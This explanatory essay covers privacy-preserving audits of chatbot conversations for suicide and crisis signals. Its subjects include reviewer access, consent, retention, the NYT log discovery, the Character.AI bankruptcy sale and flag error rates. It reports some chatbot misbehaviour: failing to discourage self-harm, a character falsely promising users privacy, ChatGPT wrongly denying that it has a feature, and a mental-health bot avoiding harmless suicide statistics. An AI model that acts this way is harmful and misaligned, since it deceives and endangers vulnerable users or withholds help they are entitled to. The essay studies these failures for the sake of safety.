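Software is good at finding what a conversation states outright, such as whether the chatbot gave a hotline number. It is worse at judging meaning that depends on the whole exchange. Suppose a man asks a chatbot in one evening how to find a new home for his dog, how to word a simple will and what to write in a card to his sister, then thanks it for its company. The chatbot answers each question well. None of his messages mentions suicide, but a clinician who read them together would want to know why he was settling his affairs that night.

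Moore and colleagues, who studied logs from people harmed by chatbot use, needed many attempts to get their model to distinguish role-play from sincere statements. They also warn that people use euphemisms for suicide. Two researchers read all 133 messages that the model flagged as expressing violent thoughts about others and rejected 51. The team read only a small random sample of the unflagged messages, so the number of missed disclosures is unknown.

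Word counts have similar weaknesses. Mazzer, Curll and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service*, counted words linked to distress and suicidality in chats with a crisis line. Both kinds became less common between the beginning and end of a conversation, but words for positive emotion also became slightly less common. People may have felt better, or they may talk less about their feelings as they say goodbye. "Stop" was the second most common term on the suicidality list, and someone has to read the chat to tell whether the person wanted the pain to stop or wanted to end the conversation.

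Who should read the conversations depends on the question. A clinician is best placed to judge the case of the man with the dog, while a domestic violence advocate would be more likely to notice that nobody had warned Joanne about her phone. Even trained readers disagree. Three of Moore and colleagues' researchers all agreed on only 74% of the 560 messages they each labelled. An audit therefore needs two people to read at least some of the same conversations independently.

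### Controlled access

A deployer that wants to know how often its chatbot misses indirect signs of suicidal intent should begin with the smallest sample that can answer the question. If clinicians read 400 randomly chosen conversations that contain such signs and find that the chatbot missed them in 20%, the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%, which is enough to show that the chatbot needs fixing. Reading 1,600 would narrow the range to 18% to 22%, but it would expose four times as many people's conversations to strangers.

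Someone outside the review team then removes identifying details. Even careful redaction can leave enough of a story to identify someone, so whoever designs the remaining controls has to assume that a reader could work out who wrote a transcript.

Reviewers read the transcripts in a secure environment, usually by logging in remotely to the data holder's server. They can read and label the text but can't download, print or copy it, and they have no web access to look people up. The data holder can end their access at any time. If it sends out files instead, it has to trust the recipient to protect and delete them.

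A reviewer can still photograph the screen or remember a name, so the server should record who opened each transcript, when, and what they searched for. Somebody outside the team should check those records, and a reviewer who searched for "Harlow Falls" would have to explain why. Contracts should forbid reviewers from identifying or contacting anyone. European regulators give such promises little weight when deciding whether data is anonymous, but a contract lets the data holder penalise misuse that the access records reveal.

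Before any results leave the server, a person who didn't produce them checks for small groups, identifying details and quotations. Liu, Peach and colleagues (2021), in *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, illustrated their method with an artificial exchange instead of quoting a full one from the British text line Shout. They also trained a language model on the whole collection of Shout conversations. Such models can reproduce their training text, so a deployer should treat a trained model as an output too, and keep it on the server unless tests show that it doesn't reproduce conversations.

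### Consent and access at three crisis lines

Crisis lines have more experience than chatbot companies with having people read conversations. Besides the Lifeline and Shout studies, *Developing Recommendations to Improve Crisis Line Supports for Public Safety Personnel* (Castillo, Clarkin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to examine contacts with Talk Suicide Canada, now the national 9-8-8 helpline.

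| | Lifeline Australia | Shout | Talk Suicide Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | Their data may be used for research | Automatic reply with the terms of service | Link to the terms for texters, recorded message for callers |
| Conversations analysed | 6,618 | About 185,600 | 118 |
| Removal of identifiers | Before researchers had access | By the charity, using a word list | By staff, by hand |
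| Researchers' access | Secure environment owned by Lifeline | Secure server | Files sent by secure transfer |

Lifeline's users are anonymous, so the researchers could not ask each one for consent. They relied on the service's general notice and approval from a university ethics committee. Eight crisis supporters read 200 transcripts from a separate collection to choose words for the distress and suicidality lists, and a researcher annotated 100 of the study's transcripts.

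Shout's researchers trained in security and ethics before they could log in. A psychologist who supervised Shout's volunteers labelled 169 conversations, and two other clinical staff checked a subset. Software trained on those labels then analysed the rest, so people had to read only a few of the conversations.

Under the Canadian plan, analysts read all 118 transcripts in full. The crisis line's terms allowed this if staff de-identified the data, an ethics board approved the research, the results were aggregate and the work would help improve the service. The hospital's ethics board and its legal and privacy offices decided that no further consent was needed. These conditions are more specific than a general permission to do research, but callers were told only that the service might monitor or record calls for quality control, and were referred to its website. Few people in crisis would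 infer from this that a hospital team might read a transcript years later.

The Canadian callers are also unusually easy to recognise, because the study selected police officers, firefighters, paramedics and others in similar jobs. Castillo and colleagues note that such people often avoid seeking help for fear that co-workers will find out. Talk Suicide's staff therefore removed names and places, along with details that someone could trace through an internet search. But most of the seven co-researchers who advise the project come from the same professions, and they might recognise a colleague if they read the transcripts.

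The Australian and British studies also left out conversations that a safety audit would need. Lifeline's researchers excluded about two thirds of answered chats because the person seeking help had sent fewer than ten messages. Some of those people may have left because the service wasn't helping. Shout's researchers excluded very long conversations as outliers, though they noted that these typically involve very high risk. An auditor studying responses to suicidal people should read these long conversations first.

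### Logs that users donate

Researchers can also get conversations directly from users through data donation, in which users export their chat histories and explicitly consent to share them. The deployer therefore doesn't choose the sample or approve the questions. Europeans have a legal right to a copy of their data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how 300 people used that right to obtain and donate their ChatGPT histories. Their conversations averaged 6 turns, compared with 1.7 in the public WildChat collection, which makes donated logs better for studying how a chatbot behaves over time.

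An export can be hard to interpret, though. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree and adds a new branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for a different answer. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each conversation and left out hidden system messages, although these can affect the replies. If a user asked for a suicide note and pressed "regenerate" until the chatbot complied, an auditor who kept only the last branch would not see the refusals.

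Most people don't donate their conversations. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible people (27%) completed the study and donated their ChatGPT histories. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026) reports that 91.7% of 205 people in Switzerland donated, but they had used a chatbot provided for the experiment and probably had less at stake than someone handing over years of private conversations. Some of them could set the terms of their donation on a dashboard. This didn't affect whether they donated, but many restricted what the researchers could use, for what purpose and for how long. If they had been offered only "yes" or "no", they would have consented to more than they wanted.

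Donors also differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares participants who donated logs from Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, with those who didn't. The 237 donors were more likely to be single, had used the service for longer and disclosed more about themselves. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The researchers corrected for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which estimates who is likely to donate and adjusts the results to match. The correction relies on assumptions about why people donate, which are hard to check.

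Joanne would be unlikely to donate her conversations, because exporting them would put them all in one file on a phone that Craig searches. Donation studies will therefore tend to miss people whose partners watch them.

Researchers also have to decide whether to keep a link between each history and its donor. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes a study that kept no link. Its consent form gave people the right to withdraw at any time but warned that the researchers couldn't delete a history once they had it. *AI-Assisted Submissions* did keep a coded link, and its researchers later invited the 767 donors to another study without telling them that they had been chosen because of their donation. The new consent form mentioned possible links to earlier research records but didn't name the ChatGPT histories. An ethics board approved this, but some donors may not have realised which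 records the form meant.

### The Stanford study of delusional spirals

Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, relied on donated logs because they had no access to a deployer's records. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they ran an online survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They found volunteers through public announcements, a private social media site, word of mouth and referrals from journalists. More logs came through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI.

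The final sample was 19 people and 4,761 conversations. The researchers left out logs in other languages, files they couldn't process and logs without signs of delusion, so the study can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users. Two participants account for 48% of the messages, so the findings depend heavily on a few people. Only four participants gave their age and gender, which makes it hard to judge whom the findings might apply to. People who were too unwell, ashamed or isolated to come forward are missing from the sample.

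A university ethics board approved the study, and everyone on the team had training in research with human subjects. With its members' consent, the Human Line Project removed identifiers from their logs before the team saw them. In the logs it received, the team used Presidio to find names and contact details and replaced those it found with invented ones. The team decided not to release the logs in full.

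Privacy protection was weaker at publication. The paper summarises each participant's case and quotes many messages word for word. Some participants had already told their stories to the press, which reduces the harm from further exposure but makes it easier to match them to their summaries. A relative who remembered an unusual phrase could find the person's summary and learn things the newspapers hadn't printed. One participant had died by suicide and could not object to publication.

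The team later used the logs to test newer chatbots. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave each model real conversation histories from 18 of the participants and scored what the model wrote next. Eight researchers read the extracts and removed identifiers that Presidio had missed. They kept the main extracts to 20 messages because they couldn't reliably de-identify longer ones.

But the longer extracts revealed more failures. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An auditor who read only short, well-redacted extracts would have underestimated the problem. The team ran the long versions separately and kept them private. This is a sensible compromise, but it stops outsiders from checking the result. The paper is inconsistent about the short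 extracts. The researchers write in the ethics statement that they are releasing them under a data use agreement, but in the limitations section that they are releasing only their code.

### When a reviewer finds someone in danger

A reviewer may read in a transcript that the user plans to die next week. Whether anyone can help depends on whether the deployer kept a link between the transcript and the user's account.

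The closest ethical guidance comes from studies that monitor suicidal people through their phones. For their *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) consulted 24 experts, including clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people who had been suicidal. Of those who answered, 94% wanted the research team to respond within 24 hours when a participant appears to be at imminent risk, and 72% wanted a response within 12. A large majority also wanted a team member to contact high-risk participants directly. The experts split evenly on whether to ask the police for a welfare check. Some considered it a last resort because American police use force more often against people from racial and ethnic minorities.

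Research teams have interpreted this duty differently. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, investigators contacted participants within 15 minutes of a high-risk answer and called their parents if they didn't respond. Investigators in *SIMON*, another phone study, chose not to monitor answers live, partly because experts don't agree on how to determine someone's current risk and partly because phones uploaded data only over Wi-Fi. They gave participants helpline numbers instead. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* adds that contacting people every time they report self-harm may discourage them from reporting it.

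This guidance fits an audit only partly. The participants had enrolled in a study and could learn beforehand whether anyone would respond to their answers, while chatbot users may not know that an audit exists. Audits are also slow. If a clinician reads a conversation six weeks later, the crisis may have passed, and a call from a stranger could frighten someone who has recovered.

A deployer can keep no link between conversations and users' identities, which best protects users from intrusion. Ethics committees accept this in suicide research. One in Mainz, Germany, approved the plan in *Study Protocol for an Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, which never asks participants for their names. Nock and colleagues' experts considered automated referrals to help sufficient when participants are anonymous. The case for having no link is strongest when the logs are old or the service promised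 anonymity. But without a link, a reviewer who reads about a child in continuing danger can't do anything.

A sealed key lets reviewers get help for a user without learning who the user is. The deployer gives each transcript a random code, and someone outside the review team holds the key, a list that matches codes to accounts. A worried reviewer sends the code to a clinician, who reads the transcript and decides whether to act. The keyholder looks up the account only if the clinician chooses to act, and records the reason. The key is still a risk, because a court could order the deployer to open it and a future manager could find other uses for it.

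With time-limited linkage, the deployer destroys the list after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. Clinicians can still act while a warning is recent, as long as reviewers read the transcripts promptly. Destroying the list achieves little if staff can still search the archive for the original conversation.

A sealed key with an expiry date is the best arrangement for recent conversations, as long as a clinician is available to respond. For older logs, and for any that leave the company, it is better to keep no link to the user. In both cases, the notice to users should state whether anyone might contact them.

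Contact can also do harm. Craig might read an email to Joanne, and a police visit could provoke him. It might be safer for the chatbot to give her the missing warning about her phone the next time she raises the subject. The deployer could arrange this through her account without any staff learning her name, although Craig might still see the reply.

### Calling the police

Deployers already face these decisions when they monitor conversations live. In September 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). But OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people.

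A Canadian case shows how much can depend on that judgement. OpenAI later told a Canadian minister that its software had flagged an account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had considered referring it to law enforcement. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, police allege, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

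OpenAI has since lowered its threshold, so a user no longer has to mention a target, means and timing before the company will consider a referral. OpenAI says it would have referred this case to the police under the new policy (The Next Web, 2026). The change is voluntary, and as of April 2026 Canada had no law requiring such reports.

The case strongly supports letting reviewers trace people who threaten others, but it is a poor guide to how often they should call the police, because it doesn't show how many similar conversations led to no harm. Applying the same threshold to suicide would send officers to many homes. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If OpenAI reported 1% of them, the police would make more than 10,000 visits a week.

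Alerting someone the user has chosen is less intrusive, but OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature works only if the user set it up beforehand. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users had never received a prompt to do so. When a colleague opened a new account and asked about the feature by voice, the chatbot at first replied that it had no such feature. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures.

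### Contractors and the strain of reading

OpenAI says trained personnel review flagged conversations in secure systems with limited access to user information. These reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns in the user's behaviour over time, so one flagged message can let them see much more of that person's history. The company doesn't say whether the reviewers are employees or contractors.

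Contractors can provide language and clinical skills that a deployer lacks. They should work on the deployer's server, where their access is logged in the same way as staff access, and should never be given transcripts to keep. The deployer should also tell users that people outside the company may read their conversations.

Reading sensitive conversations can harm the reader. In 2023 Time reported that the outsourcing company Sama had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label passages about sexual abuse, suicide and torture for OpenAI. One worker described recurring visions after reading about the abuse of a child. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. These cases don't establish how many readers are harmed, and moderators also see images and videos, which may affect them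 differently from text.

Fatigue also makes audits less accurate. Mazzer and colleagues give annotators' fatigue and bias as reasons to use software. Someone who has read about suicide all day may start to miss the indirect signs that justified human reading. Small samples help limit fatigue too. If eight reviewers share 400 conversations and two people read each one, every reviewer reads 100, which they could spread over several weeks.

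Deployers should let reviewers refuse subjects close to their own lives, avoid speed targets and pay for time with a counsellor. Reviewers also need to know before they start whether anyone can trace the users. A reviewer who reads a user's suicide plan and only then learns that nobody can reach that user may find this harder to live with than the transcript.

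## What can happen to conversations kept for auditing

After the review, the deployer has to decide how long to keep the transcripts, the labels and any key that links them to accounts. Later auditors may need them. If a clinician notices in June that the chatbot no longer warns people that their phones may be searched, auditors can use old logs to check whether the fault began with an update in February and how many people it affected. But the longer the deployer keeps the logs, the more likely a court, a buyer of the company or a thief is to get them.

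Suppose the logs have a 5% chance each year of leaving the deployer's control. A conversation kept for one month has about a 0.4% chance of being in storage when that happens, and one kept for three years has about a 14% chance. Longer retention also exposes more people at once. A deployer that flags 1,500 crisis conversations a month has about 1,500 in storage if it keeps each for a month, and 54,000 if it keeps each for three years. The benefit of longer retention grows more slowly, because deployers replace their models often and a three-year-old conversation is poor evidence of how the current chatbot behaves.

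### ChatGPT logs as evidence

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. If a user had deleted a chat that June to hide it from someone, it would have disappeared from the user's phone but not from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new chats after September, but it still had to keep the ones it had already saved.

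The publishers also asked to examine the logs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* puts their initial demand at 1.4 billion conversations. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Sizov, 2026) gives a figure of 120 million, which OpenAI negotiated down to 20 million. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI began to comply while it appealed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. In March the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more.

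OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case. By that estimate, only about 2,000 of the conversations the publishers' lawyers would receive were relevant. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. That would have exposed far fewer people, but the publishers could not have known what the search had missed. Similarly, an auditor who sees only the conversations that a suicide detector flagged cannot know which ones it missed.

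The judges decided that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules protected users well enough. Stein also reasoned that users had sent their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls are secretly recorded. People who confide in a chatbot do choose to send their messages to the company, but they don't thereby agree to let a newspaper's lawyers read them. According to OpenAI, Wang also relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case. A company that readily hands over its logs can therefore make it harder for other companies to refuse.

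OpenAI restricted what the publishers could copy or print, and masked private details. Sizov reports that, according to the publishers, OpenAI redacted so much that the court called the sample unusable. Heavy redaction may therefore protect users only until a court orders a more readable version.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers accused the company of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them. They also allege that an OpenAI engineer testified about a store of roughly 78 million de-identified conversations, which the company had built before the lawsuit and used to check for copyright infringement. If they are right, OpenAI had already done much of the work it described as too burdensome. Such a collection is attractive to lawyers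 because it has already been gathered and cleaned. Lawyers for bereaved families would find a deployer's archive of crisis transcripts just as attractive.

In November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI's use of their work was lawful, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Character.AI's logs in bankruptcy

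A court that orders a company to produce logs can limit who reads them and why, but someone who buys the company may face no such limits. Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI service, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that the company's chief executive blamed legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and investors' worries about lawsuits. Families had alleged that the company's chatbots contributed to their children's suicides. Disney offered $20 million to license some of the technology, without the users' data. Character Technologies offered the rest of its assets, including the chats, for sale.

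The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes the records a buyer would get, which came from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Some users had written about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and some had confided in characters that posed as therapists or physicians. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to risk scores if the company had flagged the user.

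American bankruptcy law has a safeguard for personal information, but it depends on the company's privacy policy. If the policy forbids transfers to outsiders, the company can make a sale that breaks it only with the court's approval, after review by a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge.

The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for an ombudsman on 27 October. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the filing and the policy, which let the company "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets. The Trustee called this ambiguous because it mentioned disclosing personal information but not selling or transferring it. The Trustee also noted that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while apparently looking for a buyer. The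 company replied that its policy permitted the sale and that the law therefore didn't require an ombudsman, though it was willing to accept one in some circumstances.

The company's reading of that clause is reasonable taken alone, but the policy also told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The characters went further. When a user asked one about privacy, it promised that anything shared "stays just between you and me". A chatbot's reply isn't company policy, but few users in distress would make that distinction. Auditors should look for such replies because they encourage people to disclose things the deployer may be unable to keep private.

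At a hearing on 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). By 18 November, the states had secured a court-appointed monitor, as Nguyen announced for Oregon's Department of Justice in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). This ombudsman must report to the court before any sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

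Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November and signed a contract three days later to buy the platform for $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's assurances about users' consent would expire when the sale closed, and that the buyer accepted no privacy rules after that. The contract also required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without anyone's further consent.

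Forty-two attorneys general objected on 23 November that the buyer could ignore deletion requests, use the data however it liked and resell it. They asked the court to reject the terms and argued that any sale must exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won its bankruptcy auction with a bid worth more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the buyer belongs to Octave Fund I, a venture fund. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the chats will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the accounts of users under 18 will not move. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI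 expects to close the deal around the end of the month.

A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". That slightly overstates this case, since the court appointed an ombudsman and the announced deal excludes children's accounts, though the data may still include children who gave a false age. The company's argument about continuity also applies only to people who still use the service. It reports about 12 million monthly users worldwide. Even if each were an American with one account, about 9 million of the 21 million US accounts would have been idle that month. If Character.AI had deleted chats after a year without activity, it would probably have had far fewer to sell.

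### Why a risk label is sensitive

An auditor who labels conversations to count them may create something easier to misuse than the conversations themselves. Someone who buys millions of chats has to search them to find the suicidal users, but someone who buys a table of risk scores can find them by sorting one column.

The label can also be wrong. Suppose software checks a million users, of whom 1,500 are suicidal, and it finds 90% of those 1,500 but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would label 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 incorrectly, so about 88% of those labeled would not be suicidal. An auditor who knows the error rates can still estimate the true total, but an insurer or employer who obtained the table would see only a name with "suicide risk" beside it. The person might never learn why their application was rejected.

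A deployer should treat such labels as carefully as the text, even where no law like Washington's requires it. The simplest precaution is to keep audit labels out of customer accounts. An auditor who wants a monthly total does not need to flag individual accounts, though a safety system may need to flag one temporarily to respond to someone in danger.

### Deleting the text early

Early deletion is the only protection that works against courts, buyers and thieves, because none of them can obtain a conversation that no longer exists. Deletion has to be routine, though, because an American company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A court can also order it to keep far more, as Wang did. If families are already suing a deployer over suicides, it can't start deleting the logs they will need.

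Deleting conversations quickly can also protect the deployer while harming users. If a chatbot encourages someone to self-harm and their relatives find out six months later, a company that keeps conversations for only 30 days may have nothing left to examine. Auditors also cannot follow a user over many months, find out when an old fault began, or reread past conversations after researchers discover a new warning sign.

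A deployer can keep some of that ability by storing only a sample of conversations. If it handles 10 million conversations a month and keeps one in a thousand for a year, it will hold 120,000 at a time instead of 120 million. However, a random sample will contain few crises. If 0.15% of conversations involved suicidal planning, the 10,000 sampled each month would include only about 15 of them, so the deployer would need to add a sample of flagged conversations and protect it more strictly.

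The deployer can also keep each old version of the chatbot. An auditor can then check whether February's update caused a fault by sending the same invented messages to the January and February versions. This exposes no users' conversations, but it can't show how many real people received the faulty response.

### Keeping scores without the text

Some deployers may want to delete conversations but keep the scores that software gave them, so that they can follow trends for years. If each score is still linked to an account, anyone who steals the scores can see who had a crisis, even without the messages. Monthly totals are much safer and are enough for most trends.

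Without the text, nobody can check whether a score was right. Suppose an auditor learns in 2028 that the 2026 software counted role-play as real suicidal thoughts. If the conversations had been kept, the auditor could run better software on them. With only the scores, the best option is to run the old and new software on the same recent conversations. If the old version flags 1,500 and the new one 1,200, the auditor can reduce the 2026 totals by a fifth. That correction assumes people used role-play about as often in 2026 as in 2028, which the auditor can no longer test.

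The deployer should therefore have people check a sample of the scores before it deletes the text, and record how often they disagreed with the software. Later auditors can use those error rates, although they can't ask new questions about the conversations.

### Destroying the linking key

If the deployer destroys the linking key, no court can demand it and no buyer can use it, but the transcripts remain.

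A buyer may also get the account archive, even if the deployer kept it from the audit team, and could then match the transcripts to the original conversations without the key. Destroying the key protects users from a buyer only if the deployer also deletes the originals or keeps the audit transcripts out of the sale.

Without the key, an auditor can't tell whether 12 dangerous responses went to 12 people or to one person who kept trying. The deployer can avoid this by counting the people affected before it destroys the key, but it can't prepare for every later complaint. If Joanne reported that the chatbot had helped her apologise to Craig, nobody could check whether the audit had included her conversation and judged it correctly.

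### Certificates of Confidentiality

Researchers can get legal protection for identifiable records they keep. A Certificate of Confidentiality, usually issued by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), forbids its holder to disclose identifiable, sensitive research records in any legal proceeding unless the person concerned consents. NIH issues certificates automatically for studies it funds that use such records. Researchers without federal funding, including those at companies, can apply for one, and NIH decides case by case whether to protect health-related studies.

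Legally, a record is identifiable if it carries even a very small risk that someone could deduce who the person is, so a redacted transcript like Joanne's could qualify. The protection is permanent and also covers copies that the researchers share with another team. It doesn't override mandatory reporting laws, such as those on child abuse, and it allows other research that follows the federal rules on human subjects.

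A certificate would have limited value to a deployer because it covers only records created or compiled for research. The university team with 10,000 suicide conversations could refuse a subpoena for its copy, but the lawyers could go to the deployer for the originals, which come from ordinary use of the chatbot rather than research. An audit meant only to improve a product may not count as research. A certificate also forbids researchers from giving the records to outsiders, which should rule out selling them, but it doesn't prevent theft.

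Certificates limit an audit less than deletion does, because the researchers keep the full text and can return to it. Outsiders who want to check the findings, however, lose access. For example, a bereaved family that believed a chatbot had failed many other users could not force the researchers to hand over those users' conversations, even if the published audit had reported very few failures.

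## How accurate the findings of a privacy-protecting audit are

If an audit finds very few failures, either the chatbot handles crises well or the auditors missed the failures. Audit fidelity is how closely an audit's findings match what happened in the conversations. Privacy protections can lower it by hiding details the auditor needs. But some of the largest errors come from using software to look for rare events, and those errors would occur even if the deployer had no privacy rules.

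### OpenAI's estimates of suicidal users

The best-known figure is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

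OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of sensitive conversations, reviewed them with outside mental health experts, and estimated how much of its traffic matched. It explains that its system has to flag some conversations wrongly to catch a useful share of the dangerous ones. But it didn't publish what share of the flags were right or what share of the dangerous conversations the system caught, so outsiders can't work out a margin of error.

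The 0.15% is a share of users, not conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. This is a third of the rate for users, even though it includes vaguer signs, probably because suicidal people also send ChatGPT many messages about other things. Two companies' figures are comparable only if both counted the same unit.

OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable. This doesn't show how reliably anyone can recognise a suicidal user. Some of the agreement may be due to chance. If two clinicians each called 80% of responses desirable at random, they would agree 68% of the time.

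In its announcement, OpenAI does not report how often suicidal users get a poor response, which is the number a safety auditor would most want. It estimates that the update reduced such responses by 65%, but gives no starting rate. A 65% reduction would leave ChatGPT mishandling 3.5% of these conversations if it had mishandled 10% before the update, and 14% if it had mishandled 40%.

In OpenAI's automated tests, the updated model met the company's standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. According to an addendum to its technical report on GPT-5, OpenAI built such tests around cases its models were getting wrong, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

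OpenAI's later publications add little. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, up from its earlier figure, but gives no new rate of suicidal planning. If the old rate still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. In October 2026 the company released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters, describes the report's findings about time spent and study tools, but none about how many teenagers were in danger.

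### Why most flags are wrong

When the danger is rare, most flags on conversations are wrong, as are most risk labels on users. Suppose 0.15% of a million conversations, or 1,500, involve suicidal planning. If software catches 95% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the rest (its specificity), it flags 1,425 dangerous conversations and misses 75. It also wrongly flags 9,985 others, so only about one flag in eight is right.

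If the deployer published the raw number of flags, it would report 11,410 dangerous conversations, nearly eight times the true number. It can correct the total if it knows the software's error rates, but a small mistake in those rates can greatly change the result. If the software actually clears 99.1% of ordinary conversations and the deployer still assumes 99%, it would estimate about 440 dangerous conversations instead of 1,500. By comparison, the noise that differential privacy adds to a large yearly count can be under 1% of that count.

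False flags accumulate when an audit counts people rather than conversations. If the software wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations, someone who has 20 of them in a week has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once. A company that wants to measure something as rare as 0.15% of weekly users therefore needs software with a far lower false-flag rate, or a good way to correct for false flags.

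Someone has to read conversations to learn how often the software is wrong. A clinician who read 400 of the 11,410 flagged conversations, chosen at random, would find about 50 that were flagged correctly. The deployer could then estimate that between roughly 1,050 and 1,800 of its flags were right. That range is wide, but it is much more informative than the raw count, and getting it exposes only 400 conversations.

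A second model could do some of the checking. If it had the same accuracy as the first and made its mistakes independently, 1,354 true flags and 100 false ones would remain, so 93% would be right. But two models are likely to make some of the same mistakes, such as mistaking a song lyric for a confession, and the deployer can't tell how many unless a person checks.

OpenAI has used AI judges to review millions of conversations and reports that the judges found some problems users did not appear to notice. Models are therefore useful for flagging possible problems, but when no user has complained, a person still has to decide whether each one is real.

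Missed conversations are much harder to find. In the example, the software missed 75 conversations among the nearly 989,000 it cleared. Someone who read 10,000 of the cleared conversations would have only about an even chance of finding any of the 75. If they found none, they could be 95% confident only that the software had missed fewer than about 300. The missed conversations probably differ from the ones it caught. OpenAI has said that when its safeguards fail to block something, the classifier has usually underestimated how serious it was, so a count of flagged conversations will tend to leave out people who describe their distress indirectly.

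Few companies have enough people to read sensitive conversation logs. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with disturbing messages.

### Slingshot AI's audit of real conversations

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, has published an unusually detailed attempt at such a check. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested Ash and six general-purpose models on four published sets of prompts, then audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash.

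Two of the test sets were too easy to be useful, since every model scored close to 100%. In another, the researchers repeated 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use 100 times each. Ash gave a potentially harmful response 6% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for the other models. When they followed up with an innocent-sounding excuse, Ash's rate doubled to 12%.

The fourth set measured how often each model directly answered 30 questions about suicide. Ash directly answered only 5% of the questions that clinicians considered least risky, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year, while OpenAI's three models answered all of them. Stamatis and colleagues accept that Ash may be avoiding the subject. They also tested every model without the safeguards that its company adds to the finished product, so the results don't show how ChatGPT or Ash responds to users.

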